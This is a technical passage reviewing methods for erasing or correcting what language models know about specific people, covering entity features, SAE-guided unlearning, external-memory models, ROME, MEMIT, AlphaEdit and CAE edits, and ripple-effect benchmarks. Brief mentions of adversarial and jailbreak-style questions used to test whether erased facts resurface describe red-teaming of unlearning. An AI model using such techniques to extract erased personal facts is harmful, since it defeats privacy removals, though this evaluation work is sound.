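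Clusters were less reliable when an entity's names looked very different. Saski Baskonia, a Spanish basketball team also known as Taugrés, scored only 0.5. An investigator who relied on clusters could miss many mentions of such an entity.

The test conditions were also favourable. The researchers put each sentence into the model twice and used the second mention, so that the model could draw on words that came after the name. They chose the 20 dimensions using the entity labels, so an investigator would first need a set of correctly labelled mentions. They also didn't test whether changing the vectors affected recall, which makes this weaker evidence of a way to control recall than the suppression and activation tests.

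Another approach is to turn a vector back into a name. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) presents the Entity Lens, which trains a small prompt-like vector to make the model write out the name of the entity that an internal vector represents. It could help check whether the model links "Taugrés" to Saski Baskonia. But it produces only one name per vector, so it would not show other entities the model was representing.

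### Features for known and unknown entities

Sparse autoencoders might also find features that correspond to particular entities. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found more general features, some active mainly for entities the model can recall facts about and others mainly for entities it can't.

They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each feature at the last token of the name:

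score for known entities = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

For example, a feature that is active for 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. The best features worked across all four entity types and were in the middle layers, later than most entity cells. "Michael Jordan" activated the known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-entity feature.

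Strengthening the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B made the model refuse to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. In another example, strengthening the known-entity feature led the model to invent details about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in larger models.

The unknown-entity feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, so it may block the extraction of facts without removing them. Because all entities share this feature, a provider cannot permanently change it for one person without affecting others.

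Training can instead change how a particular name activates these features. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, adjusted a model's weights so that the target's name would produce activations like those of an unknown person. If *z*ⱼ is the value of feature *j* before its activation function, their method minimises

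*L* = Σ max(*z*ⱼ + *c*, 0) + Σ max(*c* − *z*ⱼ, 0)

The first sum covers the known-entity features and the second covers the unknown-entity features. The researchers set *c* to 1, so the loss reaches zero when every known-entity feature is at −1 or below and every unknown-entity feature is at 1 or above.

The method needs only the person's name, not a list of facts. It could therefore affect facts that an investigator failed to find. The researchers tested it on 100 well-known people, with these results:

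| Model | Correct about the person, before | After | Correct about others, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 81.1% | 46.8% | 83.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemma 2-9B | 80.1% | 57.1% | 83.7% | 82.2% |

It removed more than the other methods tested, the best of which left 56.9% in Llama and 71.6% in Gemma. All the methods stopped before accuracy on other topics fell by more than 10%. But about half of the answers about the target remained, and Llama still answered 56.3% of questions that used jailbreak techniques.

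A test on 20 people suggests that the method affects more than the model's final answers. The researchers repeated the test that Geva and colleagues used for enrichment, which counts the tokens related to a person at the position where the name ends. Gradient ascent left this number almost unchanged, even when they continued training to suppress the answers fully, while their method reduced it considerably. This is better evidence than the change in the known- and unknown-entity features, because the method trained the model to change those features directly.

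Making a name appear unknown to the model might also help when the model invents facts about a person. It could help the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, if it led the model to refuse to answer. But a model may also make up answers about unknown people, so the provider would have to test whether it refuses or invents an answer.

### Models built with a separate memory

Some designers have given models an explicit memory so that nobody has to search for one. Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues (2020), in *Entities as Experts*, built a model with a learned vector for each of a million Wikipedia entities. After four ordinary layers, the model works as follows:

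1. It detects a mention of an entity and combines the vectors at the mention's first and last tokens into a query.
2. It compares the query with the entity vectors and selects the 100 closest matches.
3. It adds a weighted average of these to the residual stream, giving more weight to closer matches.

The model learned from Wikipedia links which vector to use, so "Charles Darwin" and "the father of natural selection" can lead to the same memory. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model scored 43.2%, compared with 37.7% for a version without the memory layer.

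The memory works only if the model selects the right entity. When asked which early aviator flew a plane called *Jason*, the model selected the Jason of Greek mythology and answered "Icarus". Such errors occurred in 13 of 100 sampled questions, and accuracy on those was much lower. The model also performed poorly on entities with fewer than 100 mentions in its training data, and it had no vector for anyone outside its fixed list. Most private individuals would fall into one of these groups.

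A provider could delete an entity's vector from such a model. But the ordinary layers were trained on the same text and could have learned some of the same facts, so the provider would still need to test for them.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep specific facts out of the weights. A program extracted 54.6 million triples from Wikipedia into a database. During training, the model learned to look up an entity and a relation, such as Napoleon and birth date, but was not trained to predict the returned value. A provider can list and delete the entries stored under a person's name.

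The largest version, with 382 million weights, scored 31.9 for the accuracy of its biographies. An ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text scored 14.0, and the much larger Llama 2-7B scored 34.0. Deleting entries also let the model pass a standard unlearning test without harming its other abilities. *Co-LMLM* (2026), a later version, reports similar results for deletion.

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) examined such deletions more closely by deleting a fact under all its listed aliases, then asking the model about it with the database on and off. Across 12,228 comparisons, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time with the database off. This figure may underestimate what the weights hold, because a model trained to look facts up may answer badly without the database.

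With the database on, how often the model still answered correctly about deleted facts depended on the remaining entries. It did so for 0.7% of deleted facts with the original database and 13.6% with small databases that the researchers had filled with similar facts. For example, after they deleted Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the model found it in an entry for the seat of government. Their software used the closest remaining entry even when the match was poor, which may have increased both figures. A provider deleting a person's employer would also need to check entries about the company that name the person.

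A more recent design, DeepSeek's Engram, stores memories by name instead of by entity (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). At each position in a text, Engram uses a fixed formula to turn each of the short token sequences ending there into row numbers, then looks up those rows in large tables of learned vectors. A gate then reduces the effect of vectors that do not fit the context.

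If the tokenizer splits "Müller" into "Mü" and "ller", the names of all people called Müller share some rows. Unrelated sequences can also share a row by chance. The gate may help separate these cases when the model runs, but clearing the rows for one person could still affect others. An alias for the same person leads to different rows. Ordinary layers also process the name and may hold facts about the person.

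According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the recent model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so an investigator with access to the model can work out exactly which rows a name uses. Before changing the memory, the investigator could compare these rows with those for namesakes and aliases to see how much they overlap.

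## Change everything that was found

Once a provider has a list of facts about a person, it has to decide what the model should answer in future. It can give the model new answers, make it say that it does not know, or train it to stop producing the listed texts. Changing everything a model has learned about a person is harder than changing a single fact, because methods that edit one fact well often fail when they edit ten facts about the same person.

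### Three ways to change the answers

Replacing a fact works well for corrections, such as changing Mia Müller's birthplace from Berlin to Kiel. It works poorly for erasure because a made-up birthplace would be a new false statement about her. If the model has learned a false murder conviction, there is no true fact to replace it with, so "unknown" is a better target. Fine-tuning on a forget set doesn't require triples or new answers, so it can also cover anecdotes and general descriptions, but it usually changes weights throughout the model.

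*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that shows the side effects of these choices. It covers 200 famous people and gives each method only the person's name and the original model. Its 13,131 questions about these people include sentences with a blank to fill, direct questions, and nine types of adversarial question, such as role play or a switch of language. Another 11,379 questions test neighbour facts. After a method erases Stephen King, for example, the model should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

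The score is roughly the share of the right answer's words that the model produces in the right order. A good method lowers the score for the person and leaves it high for neighbour facts. For the results in the table, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3 8B to erase one person at a time, then averaged over 100 people. The last column shows results from a separate test of general trivia.

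| Method | Blanks | Direct questions | Adversarial questions | Neighbour facts | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 | 52.5 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| Training to prefer invented facts | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 55.2 | 25.8 |
| Training to answer "I do not know" | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 | 59.3 |

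Training the model to prefer invented facts about the person halved its trivia score, probably because it learned to make things up more generally. Training it to refuse worked well on direct questions, but the model still completed most of the fill-in-the-blank sentences, so it had kept much of its knowledge about the person.

A provider can also use editing to make the model answer "unknown" by setting that as the new answer. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. It found that editing tended to do better on facts from the model's original training, while basic unlearning methods did better on facts added by fine-tuning. Most facts about a real person come from the original training, which favours editing. But ROME and MEMIT left the model unusable in some settings, as did gradient ascent.

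The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classifies even a successful edit as suppressing behaviour, because causal tracing may miss some of the places where the model stores a fact.

### An MLP layer as a store of keys and values

ROME, MEMIT and their successors treat the activations that a name produces in an MLP layer as a key to what the layer has stored. The layer adds the value *v* = *Wk* to the residual stream, where *k* is the list of those activations at the last token of the name and *W* is the matrix of the neurons' output weights.

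Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, derived the MEMIT update from this picture. They assume that training chose the original weights *W*₀ to fit all the stored pairs as closely as possible, in the sense of least squares. If the columns of *K*₀ are the stored keys and the columns of *V*₀ their values, this means

*W*₀*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ = *V*₀*K*₀ᵀ

The provider now wants to add new pairs, *K*₁ and *V*₁, by changing the weights by Δ. MEMIT looks for the Δ that makes the total squared error on old and new pairs as small as possible:

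‖(*W*₀ + Δ)*K*₀ − *V*₀‖² + ‖(*W*₀ + Δ)*K*₁ − *V*₁‖²

At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

(*W*₀ + Δ)(*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ) = *V*₀*K*₀ᵀ + *V*₁*K*₁ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for the original weights removes *V*₀. Write *R* = *V*₁ − *W*₀*K*₁ for the gap between the values the provider wants and those the layer now produces, and *C*₀ for *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ. The solution is

Δ = *R* *K*₁ᵀ (*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

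The inverse makes the change small in directions where the stored keys have large components. Nobody has a list of the stored keys, but the formula requires only *C*₀, which researchers estimate by running ordinary text through the model. They multiply the estimate by a weight, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly the edit protects old knowledge.

For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the model's own vector at the last token of the name. MEMIT then spreads the change over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It edits them in order, and each edit covers an equal share of the remaining gap between the model's own vector and the new one.

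### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two neurons and its output is a single number. It stores two facts: key (1, 0) gives 2 and key (0, 1) gives 1, so *W*₀ = (2, 1). A new fact has the key (1, 1). The layer now gives 3 for it, but the provider wants 6.

The gap *R* is 3. The two stored keys make *C*₀ the identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ gives a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the formula gives Δ = (1, 1). The new weights are (3, 2).

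| Key | Output before | Output wanted | After MEMIT's formula | After ROME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

MEMIT's formula allows an error of 1 on every fact. ROME, the earlier method by Meng and colleagues, requires the new fact to be exactly right and then minimises the damage to the others, which is larger here than with MEMIT. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two as versions of the same objective, with a strict condition in ROME and a squared error in MEMIT. ROME inserts one fact at a time, whereas MEMIT can insert thousands together.

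With 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the researchers reworded the prompt. ROME, applied one fact at a time, reached about 50% on both measures. After MEMIT, the true answer was still more probable for 73.7% of prompts about related entities, down from 83.5% before editing.

### Protecting other knowledge with AlphaEdit

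Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent damage to stored facts altogether. Their method multiplies the change by a projection matrix *P*, chosen so that

Δ*PK*₀ = 0

The outputs for all keys in *K*₀ then stay the same. The directions that can still be edited form the null space of the stored keys.

AlphaEdit would make no change in the worked example, because the two stored keys already use both available directions. A real layer has thousands of directions, and the method treats a direction as free if a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts hardly uses it. The projection is therefore approximate, and it protects only the knowledge that the sample represents.

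After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit also scored higher on related facts, at 67.9% compared with 51.6%, but both scores were well below the 89.5% measured before editing.

However, these totals are only weak evidence of how well MEMIT can edit several facts about one person. MEMIT does not allow two different answers for the same subject and relation, but it does allow edits to someone's birthplace and employer in the same batch. The standard test set, CounterFact, rarely includes multiple edits to the same subject, because it averages only 1.1 facts per subject.

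### Why edits to one entity collide

The prompts "John Smith's father is" and "John Smith's employer is" are identical up to the end of the name, so both produce the same key. The two edits require different values for that key, but a layer can give only one output for one input.

In the worked example, suppose two edits share the key (1, 1), with target values 6 and 0. The current output is 3, so the gaps are +3 and −3. They cancel in *RK*₁ᵀ, so Δ is zero and neither edit has any effect. Real values are long vectors that rarely cancel completely, but the formula still moves the output toward a compromise that may express neither fact.

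Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, collected 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each to study how edits to the same subject interfere with each other. When they edited two facts about one subject in GPT-J, the keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, meaning they pointed in nearly the same direction. The first edit succeeded much less often than when the second edit concerned a different subject. Making the edits one after another did not avoid the conflict, because later edits disturbed earlier ones.

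*MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) isolated the effect with two sets of 100 invented facts. Both sets used the same relations and answers, but one was entirely about John Smith, while each fact in the other was about a different person. MEMIT's success rate on the John Smith facts dropped sharply with only two facts in the batch and fell below 50% with ten. Batch size made almost no difference when the facts were about different people.

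Their remedy, MEMIT-Merge, searches for one value that makes the model give all the new answers about John Smith, each in response to its own question. This is possible because a value has thousands of numbers and later attention layers can extract different attributes from it. The researchers report success above 90% at batch sizes where ordinary MEMIT had dropped to around 50%. The full batch of 100 facts was harder:

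| Model | MEMIT, 100 people | MEMIT, one person | MEMIT-Merge, one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 38% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 31% | 67% |

Merging roughly doubled the success rate, but 29% to 49% of the edits still failed. On reworded prompts, the success rate was only 32% to 44%. A provider with a long list of corrections for one person cannot assume that a merged edit has made all of them.

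### Edits that fail when the prompt changes

Even a successful merged edit may not help ordinary users. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that models could repeat merged edits in the sentence form used for editing, but often failed when a user asked a question or gave an instruction.

They explain this with two distances. The tolerance radius is the most random noise they can add to the new value while the model still usually gives the right answer. In Qwen2.5-7B it averaged 92.9 for single edits but only 23.3 for several facts merged into one value. The deviation is how far the edit's contribution to the layer's output moves when the prompt changes from a statement to a question or instruction. It averaged 26.1, slightly more than the tolerance radius for merged facts.

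The comparison gives only a rough threshold, because rewording a prompt shifts the value in a particular direction, and that shift may do more or less harm than random noise of the same size.

Liu and colleagues trace part of the deviation to *C*₀, the term that protects stored knowledge. Its inverse is very large in directions that ordinary text rarely uses, so it can magnify small differences between two prompts. Replacing *C*₀ with the identity matrix reduced the deviation to 17.4. Their method, RoSE, makes this replacement and searches for a value that works across several forms of each question.

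When asked about the edited facts in the form of instructions, Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer 35.9% of the time after MEMIT, 34.3% after AlphaEdit, 75.1% after MEMIT-Merge and 87.3% after RoSE. For paraphrases, the rate was 66.9% after RoSE and 58.5% after MEMIT-Merge. Accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed.

Liu and colleagues argue that removing *C*₀ is safe because different subjects have almost unrelated keys, with an average similarity of 0.04. But Hu and colleagues found that a few pairs of keys overlap far more than the average, and these may include the keys for names that end in the same word, such as Madrid and Atlético de Madrid. A provider should therefore test relatives and namesakes separately.

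RoSE also has to edit all the facts about an entity together. A provider that later finds another fact would have to include the earlier corrections in the new edit. It therefore makes sense to finish the search before changing the model, and to keep a copy of the original weights.

### Consistency-Aware Editing

Erasure avoids part of this conflict. Corrections to a birthplace and an employer demand different answers from the same key, but erasure can use "unknown" for both. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, use this to remove a whole entity. Their method, CAE, works as follows:

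1. It retrieves facts about the entity from Wikidata and turns each one into a sentence with a template.
2. A language model paraphrases the sentences.
3. For each sentence, CAE records the key at the last token of the entity's name.
4. It selects the most representative keys.
5. For each selected prompt, it searches for a change to the model's activations that produces an "unknown" answer, while keeping the result close to those for the other prompts.
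6. It combines these changes into one update with MEMIT's formula and spreads the update over several layers.

A prompt that begins with the name always gives the same key, so getting different keys requires paraphrases that put different words before the name, as in "The city where Jackie Chan was born is".

Step 4 selects keys using singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors. Each key's score is the length of the part that lies along those directions. CAE keeps the highest-scoring keys until their combined score passes a threshold, such as 95% of the total. For example, the keys (3, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 1) mostly extend along the first axis. If CAE used only that direction, they would score 3, 4 and 0, and CAE would drop the third key.

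This beat random selection, 76.1 to 72.4, on a measure that averages the neighbour score with 100 minus the forget score. But it favours typical keys, so it may discard unusual wordings.

The search in step 5 balances two aims. If *h*ⱼ is the activation for prompt *j* and *δ*ⱼ the change, CAE minimises

−log *P*("unknown" | prompt *j*, *h*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼ) + *λ* ‖(*h*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼ) − *m*ⱼ‖²

Here *m*ⱼ is the average of the changed activations for the earlier prompts, and *λ* is 0.05. If the first two changed activations are (2, 0) and (4, 0), their average is (3, 0). A third at (3, 2) has a squared distance of 4 from that average, so its penalty is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2.

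Four random prompt orders gave similar results, although order could matter because each prompt follows the average of those before it. Values of *λ* from 0.01 to 0.2 also gave similar results, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributes. Comparing CAE with a version that has no penalty would test this better.

About 70 prompts per entity were enough. Prompts written by ChatGPT worked nearly as well as those from Wikidata, so the method might also work for people who have no Wikidata entry. But ChatGPT was writing about celebrities. For a private individual, the provider would have to write the prompts from its own list of facts, and the erasure would depend on how complete that list was.

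### Forgetting the person and keeping the neighbours

Han and colleagues tested CAE on 100 people from RWKU. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, with the forget score averaged over the three forms of question.

| Method | Forget score (lower is better) | Neighbour score (higher is better) | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 | 53.0 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 52.8 |
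| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 52.1 |

All three editing methods left the model's knowledge of general trivia almost unchanged, unlike several of the fine-tuning methods. The only method that caused more forgetting than CAE was instructing the model to behave as if it had forgotten the person, which left the weights unchanged and reduced the neighbour score to 55.7.

The methods that remove the most about the person also do the most damage to neighbour facts. AlphaEdit lowered the forget score by 21.5 points and the neighbour score by 6.6. MEMIT lowered them by 53.0 and 14.3, and CAE by 63.7 and 18.5. Each method removed between three and four points about the person for every neighbour point lost, so CAE's advantage is only that it removes more.

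AlphaEdit may leave so much intact because its projection protects directions defined by Wikipedia facts. Those facts probably resemble the ones about the famous people in the test, so the projection may block much of the change needed to erase the test facts.

The best result depends on the request. Han and colleagues weight forgetting and neighbour facts equally in their combined score, and this weighting favours CAE. A provider might accept more damage to neighbour facts to remove someone's medical history than to remove a film star's list of films. But the neighbours are often people too, and a damaged fact about a spouse or colleague could lead to a new complaint.

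Averages also hide large differences between entities. In a separate test on ten people, CAE reduced the neighbour score from 87.6 to 53.5, a much greater loss than in the main test. A provider should therefore measure neighbour facts for each person it erases.

Repeated requests to erase people add to the damage. Han and colleagues erased five people from one model in sequence, and the earlier erasures held. But erasing Jackie Chan cut the score for the next person on the list, identified only as "Warren", from 0.76 to 0.26 before anyone had tried to erase him. Fine-tuning has similar limits, since gradient ascent began to break the model at 30 people when Jin and colleagues erased many at once.

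### Questions that leave out the name

CAE edits the keys that a person's name produces, so it has less control over answers to questions that do not contain the name. The table gives its scores on four types of question, on the same 0–100 scale.

| Type of question | Llama 3 8B, before | After CAE | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.8 | 9.2 | 72.5 | 9.8 |
| Synonyms, including aliases | 59.0 | 6.8 | 85.6 | 23.4 |
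| Reverse (the person is the answer) | 88.0 | 29.6 | 93.5 | 25.9 |
| Multiple choice | 75.9 | 30.0 | 81.1 | 27.7 |

Both models still scored about three times as high on reverse questions as on direct ones. MEMIT and AlphaEdit did worse, scoring 47.5 and 84.3 on reverse questions in Llama 3. Han and colleagues also name synonyms as a weakness, but the figures support this only for Llama 3.1. The multiple-choice scores may include lucky guesses.

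Meng and colleagues noted that their method must process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate facts. To stop a model naming Stephen King as the author of *The Shining*, a provider may therefore have to edit the key for the book as well. The model also uses that key to recall the book's plot, characters and film version, so the edit would have to make the author unknown while restating the facts the model should keep.

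## Check the facts that should change as a consequence

When one fact about a person is corrected, other answers usually need to change too. If a provider changes someone's employer in a model, the model should also give a new answer when a user asks where that person's employer has its head office. Researchers call these related changes ripple effects. A model can pass every test on the edited fact and still fail on its ripple effects, so a provider has to test them separately.

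### Facts that change, stay or become undetermined

Suppose a model wrongly states that Mia Müller works for Aldermann, a shipbuilder in Kiel, when she works for Brandt, a publisher in Hamburg. She is married to Tom Berg and wrote the novel *Winterhafen*. The table shows the answers a provider should want from the model after correcting this error and, separately, after erasing everything the model has learned about her.

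| Question | After the correction | After the erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Where is her employer's head office? | Changes to Hamburg | Unknown |
| Does she work for Aldermann? | Changes to no | Unknown |
| Where is Aldermann's head office? | Stays Kiel | Stays Kiel |
| Who is Tom Berg's wife? | Stays Mia Müller | Unknown |
| What is Tom Berg's job? | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Who wrote *Winterhafen*? | Stays Mia Müller | Unknown |
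| What is *Winterhafen* about? | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Where does she live? | Undetermined | Unknown |

Her new employer makes it more likely that she lives in Hamburg, but she may commute. If the model learned from a separate document that she lives in Kiel, that answer may still be right. If it only guessed Kiel from her previous employer, the guess no longer has a basis. A provider without other evidence should not count either city as the correct answer in a test.

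Erasure doesn't add a new fact that would imply others, so every answer that would reveal something about her becomes "unknown". But the marriage is also a fact about Tom Berg, who may not have asked for its removal. The provider has to settle such cases before it writes the tests. The table handles the novel the way RWKU handles *The Shining*.

Questions that combine several facts can also recover an erased fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests for this by turning simple questions into ones that need several steps. For example, after Müller is erased, the model should not be able to answer "Where is the head office of the organization that employs the author of *Winterhafen*?"

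### RippleEdits

The standard test of ripple effects is RippleEdits, which Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. The abstract lists 5,000 edits, but the subsets add up to 4,000. Half of the edits are facts recently added to Wikidata, and the rest are false facts about randomly chosen or popular entities. The edits have an average of about 19 to 27 test questions each, depending on the subset.

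The benchmark has six criteria. The examples in the table follow from an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are for LLaMA 7B on popular entities. One column shows results for ROME, and the other for a prompt that begins "Imagine that" and states the new fact, without changing the weights.

| Criterion | Example | ROME | Edit in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
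| Logical generalisation | Prince is now Nicholas's sibling | 22.0% | 57.2% |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's | 37.4% | 85.1% |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Nicholas | 16.2% | 67.6% |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | 100% | 100% |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100% | 100% |
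| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | 20.6% | 78.0% |

Cohen and colleagues also tested MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into edits. On GPT-2 XL, MEND scored highest on logical generalisation, with 39.1% against 26.5% for ROME and 29.0% for MEMIT. But on both kinds of composition, it scored less than half as high as either of them.

The benchmark does not always separate facts that an edit implies from facts that it leaves undetermined. One of its rules assigns a person the same mother as their sibling, so an edit that gives Prince a new sibling would also give him a new mother. In the paper's example of relation specificity, however, his mother should not change. Neither answer follows from the edit, because half-siblings may or may not share a mother.

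In a sample of 200 failures by ROME on LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5%, declined to answer in 45%, and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest. Declining would count as a success if the goal were to erase information rather than correct it, so a provider cannot use the same scoring for both.

The scores also leave out edits that failed outright and questions the model could not answer beforehand. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 of 100 attempted edits counted towards a score, depending on the model and method, so two scores may describe quite different sets of edits.

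Newer methods do better but have not solved the problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing methods on GPT-J. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but they also broke 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit, which aims to protect existing knowledge, broke 71.2%.

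Their own method, JNO, plans the edit and its implied changes together, and rejects about 4% of requests as too risky. On Llama 3 8B it raised logical generalisation to 72.1%, from 60.5% for AlphaEdit, and relation specificity to 72.4%, from 55.7%. The researchers gave every method related facts to change and to preserve along with each edit. The scores therefore measure how well the methods make related edits together, and give little evidence of whether consequences follow by themselves.

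### MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests longer chains of facts, with two to four steps each. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also name a different person as the prime minister's spouse. The benchmark has 9,218 sets of questions based on invented edits and 1,868 based on real changes.

Before editing, GPT-J could recall every separate fact in these chains and correctly answered 40.5% of a sample of the multi-step questions. MEMIT's edits succeeded 96.2% of the time, but the edited model correctly answered only 7.0% of the questions that depended on them. With ROME, it answered 7.4%. Scoring was generous, because a question counted as correct if the model got any one of three wordings right.

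Some later results on MQuAKE should be read with care. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 answers in the usual sample of 3,000 became wrong when all the edits were applied at once, because an edit for one question changed a fact that another question depended on. Zhong and colleagues corrected the sample in September 2024. A provider that corrects facts about many people in one model could create the same conflicts in its own tests.

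### Gradient similarity

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a reason why some consequences follow and others do not. They compared the gradients of the edited fact *x* and a related fact *y*:

GradSim(*x*, *y*) = cos(∇*P*(*aₓ* | *qₓ*), ∇*P*(*aᵧ* | *qᵧ*))

Here *P*(*a* | *q*) is the probability of the model's original answer *a* to question *q*. The cosine is the inner product that Kim and colleagues used, divided by the lengths of the two gradients, so it cannot exceed 1. As before, a value near 0 means changing one fact should have almost no effect on the other.

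On RippleEdits, facts with more similar gradients tended to update more successfully, with a correlation of up to 0.85. The points formed two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and failed edits, so part of the correlation may reflect whether the edit worked at all. They do not claim that gradient similarity causes ripple effects.

An edit can have the wrong consequence even when the gradients are similar. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. The researchers wanted "Arabic", although citizenship does not determine a person's language. The gradient for the edited answer was more similar to the wrong answer's gradient than to the right one's. When the researchers edited a fact in one language and asked about it in another, similarity was close to zero and the edit mostly failed to carry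 over.

Comparing activations may predict where an edit will spread better than comparing gradients. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, compared facts using the vector at the last token of the name in one middle layer. On Llama 3 8B, the similarity of these vectors had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.80 with the change in the old answers' log-probability, compared with 0.31 to 0.47 for gradient similarity. The test included facts with no logical connection to the edit, so a provider could use this method before an edit to choose which seemingly unrelated facts to check afterwards.

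### Old facts at other layers

A model can answer two questions correctly but fail when one question combines them, and gradient similarity does not explain how. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied questions such as which currency people use in the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Early layers find "France", middle layers carry it to the end of the question, and later layers look up the currency. When they replaced the intermediate entity inside the model, for example France with China, the answer changed to match in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B.

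ROME and MEMIT edit fairly early layers. When a two-step question requires the edited fact for its second step, the model may look that fact up in a later layer, where the edit has no effect. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by applying ROME to different layers of GPT-J. The table gives accuracy on two-step questions and, from a separate test, the share of related facts for which the model still preferred the true answer.

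| Layers edited | Edited fact needed first | Edited fact needed second | Related facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

Late edits also worked less often when the question was reworded, which explains part of their poor result when the model needed the edited fact first. When the model needed the edited fact second, it did better on two-step questions after edits at layer 20 than after edits at layer 5, even though it answered far fewer direct questions about that fact correctly (28.1% compared with 79.7%). Copying the edit to six layers helped most, but it ruined related facts and made the model's text repetitive.

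A test set should include questions that use the same fact about a person at different steps. Answering "Where is Mia Müller's employer based?" requires finding her employer first and then its location. Answering "Who employs the author of *Winterhafen*?" requires identifying her as the author, since the question doesn't name her, and then finding her employer.

### Well-connected and popular entities

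Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, trained small models on invented facts about 200 entities, so they knew exactly what each model had learned. After a ROME edit, the models still gave the right answer for at least 99% of facts that shared the edited relation, but for only 17% to 57% of facts about the same entity. The models were more likely to get a fact about that entity wrong if its relation was similar to the edited one.

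In networks where a few entities had many connections, as in the real world, editing a better-connected entity did more damage, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.94. However, the researchers measured damage as the drop in accuracy over all facts. Most of the damage falls on facts about the edited entity, so an entity with more facts will produce a larger drop even if each fact is no more likely to be damaged.

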